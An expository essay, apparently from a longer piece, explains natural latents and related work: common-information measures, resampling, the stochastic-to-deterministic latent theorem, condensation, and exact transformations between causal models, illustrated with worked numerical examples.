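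The guarantee also does not extend to interventions. If Alice's causal arrows run from the temperature to all ten sensors, and Bob's run from the first group of sensors to the second, Alice and Bob will disagree about the effect of holding matches to the first group, even though their latents translate almost perfectly.

The error bounds allow for failures of mediation and redundancy, but the two agents must agree exactly about X₁ and X₂. Small disagreements can matter, because an agent who spreads a tiny probability over an enormous number of outcomes can add a lot of entropy. This affects one application that Wentworth and Lorell propose, in which a scientist who builds a theory from natural latents can be sure that its concepts will carry over to later theories, as Newtonian gravity reappears within general relativity. A later theory usually improves on the earlier one's predictions, so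 the two don't agree exactly about the observables. The guarantee would need to be extended to approximate agreement to cover this case.

The paper offers intuitions, but no theorem, about whether agents will use natural latents. A system that has to predict X₂ from X₁ through a narrow channel has a reason to keep only the smallest mediator, and a system whose conclusions must not depend on any single input has a reason to track what is redundant. Both reasons seem sound, but Bob can predict accurately using X₁ as his latent, so accurate prediction alone does not force him to do either.

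### A table with two blocks

A natural latent doesn't always exist. In the exact case, redundancy requires that f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1, which is a deterministic constraint like those in the Telephone theorem. Mediation then requires X₁ and X₂ to be independent given the value of that constraint. An exact natural latent exists only if both hold, as they do in this joint distribution:

| | X₂ = 1 | X₂ = 2 | X₂ = 3 | X₂ = 4 |
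|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ = 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ = 2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ = 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| X₁ = 4 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The block of 1s and 2s is labeled "low" and the block of 3s and 4s "high". Either variable alone reveals the block, so the label is redundant. Within a block all four combinations are equally likely, so the label also mediates between the variables. The label is therefore an exact natural latent with 1 bit of information, and by the translatability theorem every latent that explains the table must determine the label.

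If we now move 5% of the probability into the empty corners, each entry in the blocks falls to 0.11875 and each zero rises to 0.00625. X₁ and X₂ can then indicate different labels, so the label has to be read from one of them. If Alice reads it from X₁, X₁ determines it exactly, but someone who sees only X₂ will guess it wrong 5% of the time, which leaves 0.286 bits of uncertainty. The mediation error is still zero, because X₂ depends on X₁ only through the label. Every mediator that Bob could use therefore determines Alice's label to within 0.286 bits. This bound is tight, because Bob could use X₂ as his mediator, which would leave exactly 0.286 bits of uncertainty.

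### Common information

Information theorists had studied each half of this definition long before. In 1973, Peter Gács and János Körner considered two people who see X₁ and X₂ respectively, and who each have to compute something from what they see and always get the same answer. Their measure of common information is the entropy of the most informative answer they can give. Aaron Wyner's measure, from 1975, is the least information that a variable W needs in order to explain the connection between X₁ and X₂. In the notation of *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025), adapted to these variables, the two are

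C_GK = max H(f(X₁)), over all f and g such that f(X₁) = g(X₂) with probability 1

C = min I(W; X₁, X₂), over all W that mediate between X₁ and X₂

As *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* points out, the first describes the largest exactly redundant variable and the second the smallest exact mediator. The mutual information lies between them:

C_GK ≤ I(X₁; X₂) ≤ C

According to *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017), each of the two measures equals the mutual information if and only if X₁ and X₂ are independent given their common part, the variable that achieves C_GK. A common part that makes them independent is an exact natural latent, so an exact natural latent exists if and only if the two measures and the mutual information are all equal.

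We can find the common part by drawing a graph that links a value of X₁ to a value of X₂ whenever the two can occur together. Two people who always agree must give the same answer throughout any connected piece of this graph, so the most they can report is which piece their values are in. The original table has two pieces. After the change, every value of X₁ can occur with every value of X₂, so there is only one piece and they have nothing to report.

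| | Two separate blocks | 5% in the corners |
|---|---|---|
| Gács–Körner common information | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Mutual information | 1 bit | 0.714 bits |
| Wyner common information | 1 bit | 0.942 bits |

The Gács–Körner value would also be zero if only a billionth of the probability were in the corners. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) notes that this measure is discontinuous in the distribution, while Wyner's is continuous. The Wyner value of 0.942 bits comes from a hidden fair bit. Each variable's label copies this bit with an error rate of about 2.6%, so the two labels disagree 5% of the time. If Bob uses the hidden bit as his latent, he is left with at most 0.17 bits of uncertainty about Alice's label.

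Almost any real-world noise would destroy an exact natural latent, so the theory is useful in practice only if approximate natural latents are common and have small errors.

### Chains, gases and dice

Wentworth and Lorell describe three kinds of system in which they expect approximate natural latents, but they don't calculate the errors. One is a Markov chain with a separation of timescales. After enough steps, part of its state has almost certainly stayed the same, while the rest has been scrambled. The unchanged part should then be a natural latent between the first state and the last.

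The chain of bits that illustrated the Telephone theorem has this form. The conserved bit is an exactly redundant variable between the start and step ten, and its mediation error is the 0.008 bits that the noisy bit still carries. The two errors also show which bits belong in the latent at each distance, which the Telephone theorem's single limiting summary does not, though they don't determine how large an error is acceptable. After 100 steps, leaving the slowly decaying third bit's starting value out of the latent gives a mediation error of 0.92 bits, while including it gives a redundancy error of only 0.08 bits. After 100,000 steps, leaving it out gives almost no mediation error, while including it gives a redundancy error of 1 bit.

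The second system is a gas at equilibrium in a fixed container. Any chunk that contains many molecules gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and all such chunks give nearly the same estimate. Chaos makes the detailed states of well-separated chunks nearly independent given the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that temperature should be an approximate natural latent over the chunks.

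The third is a die of unknown bias rolled 1,000 times. The rolls are independent given the bias, but a single roll gives little information about it, so the bias is not redundant over single rolls. It can still be estimated almost as well without any one roll, which is a weaker kind of redundancy with an error bound that grows with the number of rolls. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend treating the first 500 rolls as X₁ and the last 500 as X₂, so that each half gives roughly the same estimate of the bias.

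"Roughly the same" is hard to quantify, however. The bias is a real number, and no finite run of rolls determines a real number exactly, so H(bias | X₁) is infinite. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* uses a more lenient measure, I(Λ; X₂ | X₁), which is the information the second half of the rolls adds about the bias once the first half is known. This measure also allows latents that contain noise of their own, and it is never larger than H(Λ | X₁). For a two-sided die it is about half a bit, and more rolls don't reduce it. The second half doubles the sample, which halves the variance of the estimate, and halving the variance provides half a bit of information however precise the estimate already was. An ordinary die has five free probabilities, so by the same reasoning the measure would be about 2.5 bits.

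Rounding the bias helps with redundancy but not with the total. A coarsely rounded bias is easy to read from either half, but it leaves unexplained the finer agreement between them. The same post derives an identity that links the errors for any latent and any distribution:

I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ)

The left side is the sum of the two redundancy errors, and the last term is the mediation error. If the mediation error is zero, the redundancy errors sum to at least Wyner's common information minus the mutual information.

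For two normally distributed variables with correlation ρ, that gap is log₂(1 + ρ), so a perfect mediator has a redundancy error of at least ½ · log₂(1 + ρ) for one of the variables. This minimum is 0.42 bits at ρ = 0.8 and approaches half a bit as ρ approaches 1. Allowing a mediation error of 0.05 bits lowers the minimum at ρ = 0.8 to 0.26 bits. The lowest achievable value for the larger of the two errors is about 0.16 bits at ρ = 0.8 and about 0.21 bits as ρ approaches 1.

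These floors mean that better measurements of a continuous quantity will not make it an arbitrarily good natural latent. For large systems this may not matter much. If each chunk of gas contains 10²⁰ molecules, each chunk determines the temperature to about one part in 10¹⁰, or about 33 bits, so a floor of half a bit is small by comparison. For two variables that share only a bit or so, a floor of a fifth of a bit is a substantial loss, and their latent arguably should not be called natural.

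### Information that no single part contains

Some systems have strongly related variables but no natural latent, even an approximate one. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair coin flips, coded as 0 and 1, and let X₃ = X₁ XOR X₂, which is 1 exactly when the flips differ. Any two of these variables are independent of each other but together determine the third. With three variables, mediation means that they are all independent given Λ, and redundancy means that each one determines Λ.

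A redundant Λ would have to be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone. These are independent, so Λ must be a constant. A constant mediates only if all three variables are independent, but together they carry 2 bits, while three independent fair bits would carry 3, so the mediation error is 1 bit. Allowing approximate redundancy doesn't help much. If each variable determines Λ to within ε bits, the first theorem implies that Λ has at most 2ε bits of entropy, and the mediation error is then at least 1 − 6ε bits.

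The relation among these variables is synergistic information, which the parts carry together but not separately. To take a more familiar case, a carbon atom in a given state could belong to a dog, a cat or an elephant, so the fact that the animal is a dog is not redundant over its atoms.

The usual reply is to use larger chunks. One can recognise a dog from its head, its bark or any cell that contains its DNA, each of which involves very many atoms. Larger chunks also worked for the sensors and the dice. They help with learning the general properties of dogs too, not just identifying one animal. A single dog may have three legs, but two random groups of 1,000 dogs will have nearly the same statistics.

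For the XOR variables, larger chunks produce too many natural latents. The natural latent between the pair (X₁, X₂) and X₃ is X₃, while the one between (X₁, X₃) and X₂ is X₂. Each grouping gives a different bit, independent of the others, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one. Some systems may also have no suitable small chunks. In a precisely built nanomachine, the position of one arm might be compatible both with gathering material and with moving about, so an observer would have to look at a large part of the machine to tell what it is doing.

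Another proposal drops the requirement that single parts reveal the latent and instead requires that most random samples of, say, 2% of the parts do. This works for the dog example, but it doesn't guarantee that the parts are independent given the latent. Cryptographers can split a secret into shares so that any k of them reveal it and any k − 1 reveal nothing. The secret meets the new requirement if k is at most 2% of the number of shares. But in the standard scheme, someone who knows the secret and k − 1 shares can calculate all the others, so the secret is far from being a mediator.

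Grouping is also circular, because to collect two samples of dogs, one already has to tell dogs from other animals. Clustering algorithms deal with this by alternating between assigning animals to groups and re-estimating what each group has in common until neither changes. Different starting points often lead to the same groups, but not always.

### Which variables to start from

The theorems take X₁ and X₂ as given, and Wentworth and Lorell state explicitly that the agents must agree on some way to divide the observations. The centre-of-mass objection that Chan and colleagues raised shows that dividing the same system differently can leave no shared information between the parts. Suppose that two particles on a line are always 2 units apart, with the midpoint at +3 or −3 and either particle on the right, and that all four arrangements are equally likely. The positions of the particles are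 then (4, 2), (2, 4), (−2, −4) or (−4, −2). Either position determines the other, so there is a natural latent between them with 2 bits of information. If the same arrangements are described by the midpoint and the signed separation, which is +2 or −2, the two variables are independent, and the only natural latent between them is a constant.

Wentworth's reply that physics is local is stronger than it may first appear. The conditions don't depend on how one encodes each variable, because relabelling the values of X₁ alone, or of X₂ alone, changes neither error. Only a description that mixes the two variables can change the errors. So if each variable covers one small region of space and time, the choice of how to describe that region doesn't affect them. An animal's or a robot's sensors also sit in particular places, so their inputs are already divided roughly this way.

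Locality doesn't determine the size of the regions, and the sensors, dice and XOR variables all show that size can determine whether a natural latent exists and which one it is. It is also unclear which descriptions count as local. Mixing each region only with its neighbours seems acceptable, but many such steps in a row can mix the whole system. Locality helps less when the observables are abstract, such as the words of a text or the activations of a neural network, because two agents could divide these up differently without violating any law of physics.

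## Computing shared latent variables from a joint distribution

The examples so far started with a known latent and used the theorems only to check whether it was natural. A learner that has only the joint distribution of the observables must also find the latent. Any conditional distribution P(λ | x) defines a latent variable Λ over observables X, because combining it with P(x) gives a full joint distribution over both. There are infinitely many such distributions, so the learner can't check them all and needs a way to construct a good one.

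### Redrawing one variable at a time

The resampling definition in claim 2b is also an algorithm. It draws an initial state from the joint distribution, then cycles through the variables many times, redrawing each one given the others. It keeps whatever information about the initial state remains in the final state.

In the table with two separate blocks, suppose the starting state is X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2. Redrawing X₁ given X₂ = 2 can only give 1 or 2, and redrawing X₂ given the new X₁ can also only give 1 or 2. Both variables therefore stay in the low block however many times they are redrawn, and this block label is the only information about the starting state that the procedure preserves.

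Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling and use it to draw samples from distributions that are too complicated to sample directly. They want the results not to depend on the starting point, because a run that gets stuck in one block gives a misleading picture of the whole table. Wentworth instead uses the procedure to find what stays fixed as it runs.

He argued that this part includes everything that can survive at a distance under the Telephone theorem. Suppose two successive Markov blankets B₁ and B₂ share no variables, and some quantity passes between them exactly, so that f(B₁) = g(B₂). Each redraw changes one variable, which lies in at most one of the blankets. If it lies in B₁, then g(B₂) stays the same. The redraw can only produce values that are possible given the other variables, so f(B₁) must still equal g(B₂) and therefore stays the same too. The same reasoning applies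 to every later pair of blankets, so resampling conserves any quantity that passes exactly along the whole chain.

This argument is only a sketch, because the Telephone theorem gives constraints that become exact in the limit, and resampling can erode a constraint that is only nearly exact. If we move 5% of the table's probability into the corners, each redraw has a 5% chance of switching the label. The label still matches the original with probability 0.795 after five redraws, but only 0.503 after fifty. Resampling forever would conserve nothing, although the two variables share 0.714 bits. Endless resampling would also destroy a bit that flips with probability 0.0001 at each step of a chain, even if the chain were only three steps long. Fixing the argument would require specifying how many redraws correspond to a given distance.

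### A resampled copy as the latent

Wentworth and his coauthor David Lorell later avoided the infinite limit by resampling only once. They draw a new value X′ᵢ for each variable, given the original values of all the others, and use the whole set of new values as the latent:

P(x′ | x) = ∏ᵢ P(Xᵢ = x′ᵢ | all the other variables in x)

For example, let X₁, X₂ and X₃ each be 500 rolls of the same biased die. To produce X′₁, we infer a distribution over the bias from the 1,000 rolls in X₂ and X₃, draw a bias from it, and simulate 500 rolls with that bias. We produce X′₂ and X′₃ the same way, drawing a new bias for each. The individual rolls in X′ are new, but the biases used are close to the original one, so X′ contains little information about the original rolls except their bias.

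Suppose there are at least three observables and some latent has a mediation error of ε and a redundancy error of δ. Then X′ has a redundancy error of at most 9ε + 7δ, and its mediation error is no larger than that. So if X′ has a large error, no very good natural latent exists. Wentworth and Lorell tried this on 24 noisy measurements of a normally distributed quantity, with noise half as large as the quantity's spread. The quantity itself mediates perfectly and has a redundancy error of 2.139 bits over single measurements, while X′ has a mediation error of 0.001 bits and a redundancy error of 2.131 bits. These errors are well below the bound, but the bound rules out little, since a latent with both errors equal to 0.14 bits would still be consistent with it.

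### Latents that contain noise

X′ works as a latent for the original two-block table, but it contains more information than it needs to. Its entropy is 3 bits. One bit is the label, and the other two record which values the fresh draws took within the block, which are independent of X₁ and X₂ once the label is known.

Whether such noise matters depends on how one measures redundancy. A deterministic natural latent must meet the original redundancy condition, that H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are low. A stochastic natural latent only has to meet a weaker one, that I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) are low. The mediation condition is the same for both. X′ is an exact stochastic natural latent for the table, but it has a redundancy error of 2 bits under the deterministic condition.

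Noise weakens the guarantee that one agent's concepts can be translated into another's. If Alice's latent is the label plus her own coin flip, nobody can work it out from Bob's latent. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem for stochastic latents, stated in March 2025, guarantees only that Alice's latent adds no information about the observables for someone who already knows Bob's. By contrast, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* shows that two deterministic natural latents approximately determine each other.

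Rounding can often turn a stochastic latent into a deterministic one. A comment on *$500 Bounty Problem* (2025) describes a coin with its bias written on a label. Somebody tosses the coin in two batches of 200, and X₁ and X₂ are the numbers of heads in the first and second batches. The tosses can't determine the later digits of the label, so the comment proposes keeping only the first binary digit, which shows whether the bias is above one half. As with the die, finer rounding improves mediation but makes the latent less redundant. If all biases are equally likely and the rounded latents are read from the first batch, the errors in bits are approximately as follows.

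| Latent | Mediation error | Sum of the two redundancy errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full label, with redundancy measured as for a stochastic latent | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Half of the range that contains the share of heads | 1.86 | 0.13 | 1.99 |
| Quarter of the range | 1.08 | 0.35 | 1.43 |
| Eighth of the range | 0.49 | 0.76 | 1.25 |

The share of heads in all 400 tosses, with a suitable amount of random error added, is a better stochastic latent than the full label. Its total is only about 0.62 bits, about half the total from recording the eighth of the range.

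### The conjecture and its two proofs

Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever a good stochastic natural latent exists, a nearly as good deterministic one exists too. This holds in the exact case because the table of X₁ and X₂ must split into blocks, as in the first example, and the block label is a deterministic natural latent. They offered a $500 bounty for the approximate case on 21 April 2025.

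Nobody had claimed it by 22 August, when Wentworth and Lorell posted their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". The proof replaces Λ with a copy redrawn from its distribution given X₂ alone, which makes one of the two redundancy errors exactly zero. It then improves this copy until no error can fall without another rising. At that point, any two latent values that are possible for the same value of X₂ are interchangeable, so merging all such values gives a latent that X₂ determines. The resulting error was supposed to be at most about nine times the original. Wentworth and Lorell expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on this result.

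Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found that the first step was invalid because it relied on a false lemma, which said that redrawing the latent increases its redundancy errors by at most a constant factor. They tried to rescue the result, as did Wentworth and Lorell. In *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, Harwood noted that any function of X₁ and X₂ has redundancy errors of at most H(X₂ | X₁) and H(X₁ | X₂), since someone who sees one observable is missing only the other. This covers pairs that nearly determine each other. Difficult pairs, like the batches of tosses, share some information but also have a lot of detail of their own. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* followed in January 2026, and Gillen and Harwood also studied observables with only two values.

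On 11 August 2026, Lorell, in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, announced a new proof. It shows that there is a constant C such that, for any two observables with finitely many values and any latent Λ, some function Γ of the observables satisfies

I(X₁; X₂ | Γ) + H(Γ | X₁) + H(Γ | X₂) ≤ C · [ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) ]

with C = 1771. Lorell spent about a month getting large language models to write the proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check every step. He gave no version in prose, describing the proof as unfit for human company, and it does not show how to construct Γ.

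A machine-checked proof can still fail to prove what its author intended if the formal statement is wrong. Before Lorell's post appeared, a commenter had written a formal statement of the same conjecture by hand. The commenter used Lorell's files to prove this version too, and checked the proof with a tool that is harder to fool than Lean's usual checker. Other readers compared Lorell's definitions with the intended theorem and found no mismatch. The result therefore seems correct, although apparently nobody yet understands why it is true.

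The constant C is a bigger limitation. A Γ that never varies has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is I(X₁; X₂), so the theorem is informative only if its bound is lower than that. For the two chunks of gas, which share about 33 bits, even a well-chosen stochastic latent has a total error of about 0.62 bits, as for the coin, so the bound is about 1,100 bits. Commenters later posted proofs that lower C to 698 and then to 96, but even 96 gives a bound of about 60 bits, still above the 33 bits the chunks share. Lorell's numerical experiments suggested that the true value of C is near 1.84, and a commenter has since reported a proof that it is at least 1.948. If C were 2, the bound for the gas would be about 1.2 bits.

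The theorem limits only the sum of the three errors. It doesn't guarantee a Γ that mediates at least as well as Λ and is not much less redundant, and another comment gives a counterexample to that stronger claim. Let X₁ be a fair bit and let X₂ copy it with an error rate of 5%. Let Λ reveal X₁ one time in a hundred and otherwise be blank. This Λ mediates very slightly better than a constant, and its redundancy errors sum to 0.003 bits. Any Γ that mediates better than a constant has to vary, and for these two bits any Γ that varies has at least 0.286 bits of redundancy error. Making Λ reveal X₁ even less often increases the ratio of Γ's redundancy error to Λ's without limit. A stochastic latent can be informative only occasionally, but a function of the observables can do this only by using some of their randomness.

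In their September 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell stated the translatability theorem and their other theorems for deterministic latents, and proved them without using the conjecture. The conjecture gives a reason to search for stochastic latents, which are easier to detect, in the hope of finding deterministic ones.

### A test on data

A test that Wentworth and Lorell proposed with their first proof avoids constructing a latent at all. It looks for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two:

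I(X₁; X₂ | X₃) ≈ 0, I(X₁; X₃ | X₂) ≈ 0, I(X₂; X₃ | X₁) ≈ 0

If each pair of the variables X₁, X₂ and X₃ is independent given the third, any of the three can serve as the latent between the other two. With X₃ as the latent, the mediation condition is that X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₃. The stochastic redundancy conditions are that X₃ is independent of X₂ given X₁, and independent of X₁ given X₂. The next step would be to compute the deterministic constraint that links the three variables.

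Three single sensors on the gas box do only moderately well, since any two share 0.32 bits and still share 0.09 bits once the third is known. Three groups of five sensors do much better, with at most 0.043 bits remaining, because each group nearly determines the temperature. The three XOR variables fail because any two share a full bit given the third. Three unrelated variables pass trivially, so one must also check that the variables share some information.

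The test needs only observational data, but it doesn't show whether one variable in a passing triple causes the other two or all three have a common cause. Testing every triple also takes a lot of computation, since a thousand variables contain about 166 million triples, and estimating conditional information reliably takes a lot of data when each variable has many values.

### Condensation

With more than two observables, some information may be common to all of them and some to only a few. A single natural latent cannot represent this distinction well. Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) assigns a separate latent variable to each group of observables.

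*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the idea with an information desk. A clerk has to answer questions from a fixed list and keeps the answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it is relevant to. Visitors may ask several questions at once, and the clerk then fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The only goal is to minimize the total amount of text fetched. If the same material is copied into two notebooks, the clerk fetches it twice for a visitor who asks both questions. Putting everything in one notebook avoids the duplication, but the clerk then fetches irrelevant text for a visitor who asks only one question.

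In the mathematical version, the questions are given variables X₁, …, Xₙ, and the notebooks are latent variables. There is one latent Y_A for each non-empty set A of given variables, and A is called its scope. With three variables there are seven possible scopes, and as Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary Condensation*, points out, most of them usually stay empty. The latents whose scope includes i must together be enough to rebuild Xᵢ exactly. For a set B of questions, the conditioned score is

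score(B) = Σ H(Y_A | all latents with a larger scope containing A), summed over every A that overlaps B

The entropy is conditional because the clerk always fetches the broader notebooks along with a narrower one, and so can use them to interpret it. No score can be lower than H(X_B), the entropy of the answers. A condensation is perfect if its score equals H(X_B) for every B.

For example, suppose the given variables are weather reports from three towns. Each report states the season (summer or winter) and whether the town had a local shower. The first two towns lie in the same valley, and their reports also state whether there is fog in it. If all five facts (the season, the fog and the three showers) are independent and each is equally likely to go either way, the scores in bits are as follows.

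| Reports requested | Minimum | Facts sorted by scope | Everything in one notebook | One notebook per town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Town 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Towns 1 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| All three | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 |

The sorted version records the season in a notebook for all three towns, the fog in one for towns 1 and 2, and each shower in its own notebook. This is a perfect condensation, but the three reports have no natural latent, at least if it must be recoverable from each report. Only the season appears in all three, and it doesn't explain why the first two agree about the fog.

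Eisenstat's correspondence theorem applies to any two perfect condensations of the same variables. For every scope A, the latents in one condensation whose scopes contain A are jointly a function of the corresponding latents in the other. The individual notebooks need not match. For example, another modeller could use the valley notebook to record whether exactly one of "summer" and "fog" is true, instead of the fog itself. This entry is useless alone, but together with the season it determines whether there is fog, so the scores don't change. The two modellers agree about the season, and about the season and fog taken together, but not about the fog alone.

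For imperfect condensations, one can nearly recover a group of latents in one model from a slightly larger group in the other. The error depends on how far the scores are from their minimum and how far the latents depart from the expected pattern of independence. *Research Directions in Condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) calls this result the objectivity theorem.

*A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows how to convert between the two theories. A natural latent always yields a condensation, with the latent at the top and the remaining detail of each variable at the bottom, though the error doubles. In the other direction, collecting every latent with more than one variable in its scope gives a weak natural latent, which one can recover even when any one variable is missing. For the weather reports, this is the season and the fog, which any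 two reports reveal. A group of variables has a natural latent in the usual, stronger sense when no smaller group within it shares anything beyond what the whole group shares. The agreement theorem for natural latents then follows as a special case of Eisenstat's.

Condensation also makes some progress on the gear example, where natural latents leave the rotation speed ω and temperature T mixed together. If the questions are only about patches of the gear, ω and T have the same scope, because every patch reveals both. Adding a tachometer reading, which depends only on ω, and a thermometer reading, which depends only on T, gives them different scopes. If ω and T are independent, any perfect condensation must now separate them. So the discreteness that claim 1b requires may come partly from what people want to know about gears. This fits Eisenstat's view, which Demski reports, that Wentworth's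 theory makes concepts too objective and that different minds can share concepts without there being one correct set.

The dependence on the questions is also a weakness. The theorems need the clerk to fetch every notebook with a matching tag, a rule Demski finds hard to justify. A perfect condensation doesn't always exist. For the XOR variables, if each variable has its own notebook, a visitor who asks for all three gets 3 bits, while the minimum is 2. Storing only X₁ and X₂, and tagging both notebooks with X₃ as well, removes that excess, but a visitor who asks only for X₃ then gets 2 bits instead of 1, and the scores don't determine which arrangement is better.

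### What the computation costs

None of these methods is guaranteed to be computationally feasible for a learner. Condensation counts only the work of fetching information and, as Demski points out, ignores the work of decoding it. It also has a very large number of possible arrangements. Gillen and Chiang illustrate the theory with 36 points in four clusters, and 36 variables have about 69 billion possible scopes. Lorell's theorem shows that Γ exists, but finding it by trying every possibility would mean checking 10,480,142,147 ways to group the 16 cells of the table with probability in its corners.

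Resampling appears to take less computation because, in a sparse Bayes net, redrawing a variable requires only the values in its Markov blanket. But a run may need a great many steps to lose all the information about its initial state that resampling can remove. Until then, a slowly changing quantity looks the same as a conserved one. The output is also only a sample of final states, so the learner still has to work out which function of the variables stayed the same.

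Even a single redraw can be infeasible. Suppose that X₁ is a pair of very large prime numbers and X₂ is their product. The product is an exact natural latent that is easy to compute from either variable. But redrawing X₁ given X₂ requires factoring the product, which no known method can do in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. The latent itself can also be infeasible to compute. If X₁ and X₂ encode the same secret number with two unrelated functions of the cryptographic kind that Chan and colleagues describe, either one determines the secret, so an exact natural latent exists. Yet two learners, one seeing only X₁ and the other only X₂, would presumably have no practical way to compute the same latent.

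## When a high-level causal model is true to a low-level one

The natural-latent theorems concern only joint distributions, so even if a variable is a perfect natural latent, someone using it could wrongly predict the effect of intervening on it.

Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, illustrate the problem with total cholesterol, the sum of LDL and HDL cholesterol in the blood. In their example, LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that each unit of LDL adds 2 to a person's risk score and each unit of HDL subtracts 1. If neither kind falls, raising the total by one unit can change the score by anything from −1, when the extra unit is all HDL, to +2, when it is all LDL. A diet that adds two units of LDL and removes one of HDL also raises the total by one, but it raises the score by 5.

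Suppose everyone in a population has exactly twice as much LDL as HDL. A person with k units of HDL has 2k units of LDL, a total of 3k, and a risk score of 2 · 2k − k = 3k. The LDL level, the HDL level and the score each determine the total, and the total determines all three, so the total is an exact natural latent over them. The score also rises by exactly 1 for each extra unit of total cholesterol. A doctor who took this for a causal effect would expect a drug that adds one unit of HDL to raise the score by 1, but the drug would lower it by 1. No amount of data on the three quantities in this population could reveal the mistake, because everyone in it has the same ratio of LDL to HDL.

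Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous when the value of the manipulated variable does not determine the values of its underlying causes. In their numerical example, each kind of cholesterol is either low or high.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of people | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| high | low | medium | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 0.32 | 0.8 |
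| high | high | high | 0.08 | 0.3 |

About 61% of people with a medium total have heart disease, against 48% of the whole population. But a treatment that gives everyone a medium total could bring the rate down to 10% or up to 80%. A randomised trial would yield a single figure, without showing that it depended on which drug the doctors used. Spirtes and Scheines suggest reporting the whole range, putting a prior probability on the different ways of reaching a medium total, or answering "can't tell".

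The problem disappears in another case they describe, where the probability of heart disease is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8 depending only on whether total cholesterol is low, medium or high. Setting the total to medium then has a determinate effect on heart disease, however a treatment does it. Its effect on another disease that depends on HDL alone would still be ambiguous, so one can't call a variable safe to intervene on without saying which effects one cares about.

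### Structural causal models

Comparing interventions at two levels requires a model that predicts their effects. A structural causal model has exogenous variables, which represent outside influences and noise, and endogenous variables, which the model explains. Each endogenous variable has an equation that computes it from its parents and the noise:

xᵢ = fᵢ(parents of xᵢ, u)

Here the context u is a full list of values for the exogenous variables. Given u, one can solve the equations in the order of the arrows. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. For a model M and an intervention i, M(u, i) is the resulting state of all the endogenous variables. A probability distribution over contexts gives a joint distribution over these variables for each intervention.

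In the gas box, T = U₁. S equals T if U₂ is "accurate", which it is nine times in ten, and is the opposite of T otherwise. Holding a match to the sensor replaces only the equation for S.

Modellers often also make an important choice about which interventions to allow, because some are impossible to carry out and others are of no interest.

### Exact transformations

Some early trials of diets that changed total cholesterol found that a higher total increased heart disease, while others found that it reduced the disease. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) attributes the conflict to an invalid step from a model with LDL and HDL to a model with only their sum. The paper defines a valid step as follows.

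Let τ be a function that turns each low-level state into a high-level one, such as the function that adds up the two kinds of cholesterol. Let ω be a function that turns each allowed low-level intervention into a high-level one. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level model if, for every allowed intervention i,

τ(P_low under do(i)) = P_high under do(ω(i))

where τ(P) is the distribution of the summary when the low-level state has distribution P. On the left, one intervenes in the detailed model and then summarises the result. On the right, one translates the intervention first and lets the high-level model predict the result. The two routes must give the same distribution. (Category theorists express this kind of condition with functors.)

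Every allowed high-level intervention must also correspond to at least one low-level intervention, and ω must preserve order, meaning that if one low-level intervention extends another by setting more variables, its translation must extend or equal the other's translation. To see why, suppose X₁ is always 1 unless someone changes it, and the high-level variable is X₁ + X₂. Setting X₂ to 0 makes the sum 1, and then also setting X₁ to 0 makes it 0. Without the rule, ω could translate these as "set the sum to 1" and "set the sum to 0". The second low-level intervention only adds to the first, but someone using the high-level model would have to undo the first to perform the second.

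Rubenstein and colleagues prove that some common simplifications are exact. One theorem concerns averages. Suppose that n causes have linear effects on m other variables, and that one unit of any cause adds the same total amount a across all m of them. Then

mean effect = (an/m) · mean cause + mean noise

and the two means form an exact transformation of the original model. For example, suppose that two heaters stand in two rooms, and that each kilowatt from a heater warms its own room by 3 degrees and the other room by 1. Both heaters add 4 degrees in total, so one more kilowatt of average power raises the average temperature by 4 · 2/2 = 4 degrees, however the heaters share the load. (Rubenstein and colleagues print the coefficient as a/m, apparently a slip, which would give 2 degrees here.) LDL and HDL fail the condition because one adds 2 to the risk score and the other −1.

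The allowed interventions in this theorem set all the causes, all the effects, or both. Setting only one heater isn't allowed, because the average would still vary with the other heater, and no intervention on the average leaves it varying.

Another theorem relates a process in time to its equilibrium. Suppose two connected rooms each warm the other a moment later. A graph of the temperatures at every moment has no loops, because all its arrows run forward in time. But in a model of the final temperatures, each room's temperature depends on the other's. Rubenstein and colleagues show that such a looped model can be an exact transformation of the loop-free one if the process is linear and settles down, the noise stays constant, and the interventions hold a variable fixed for all time.

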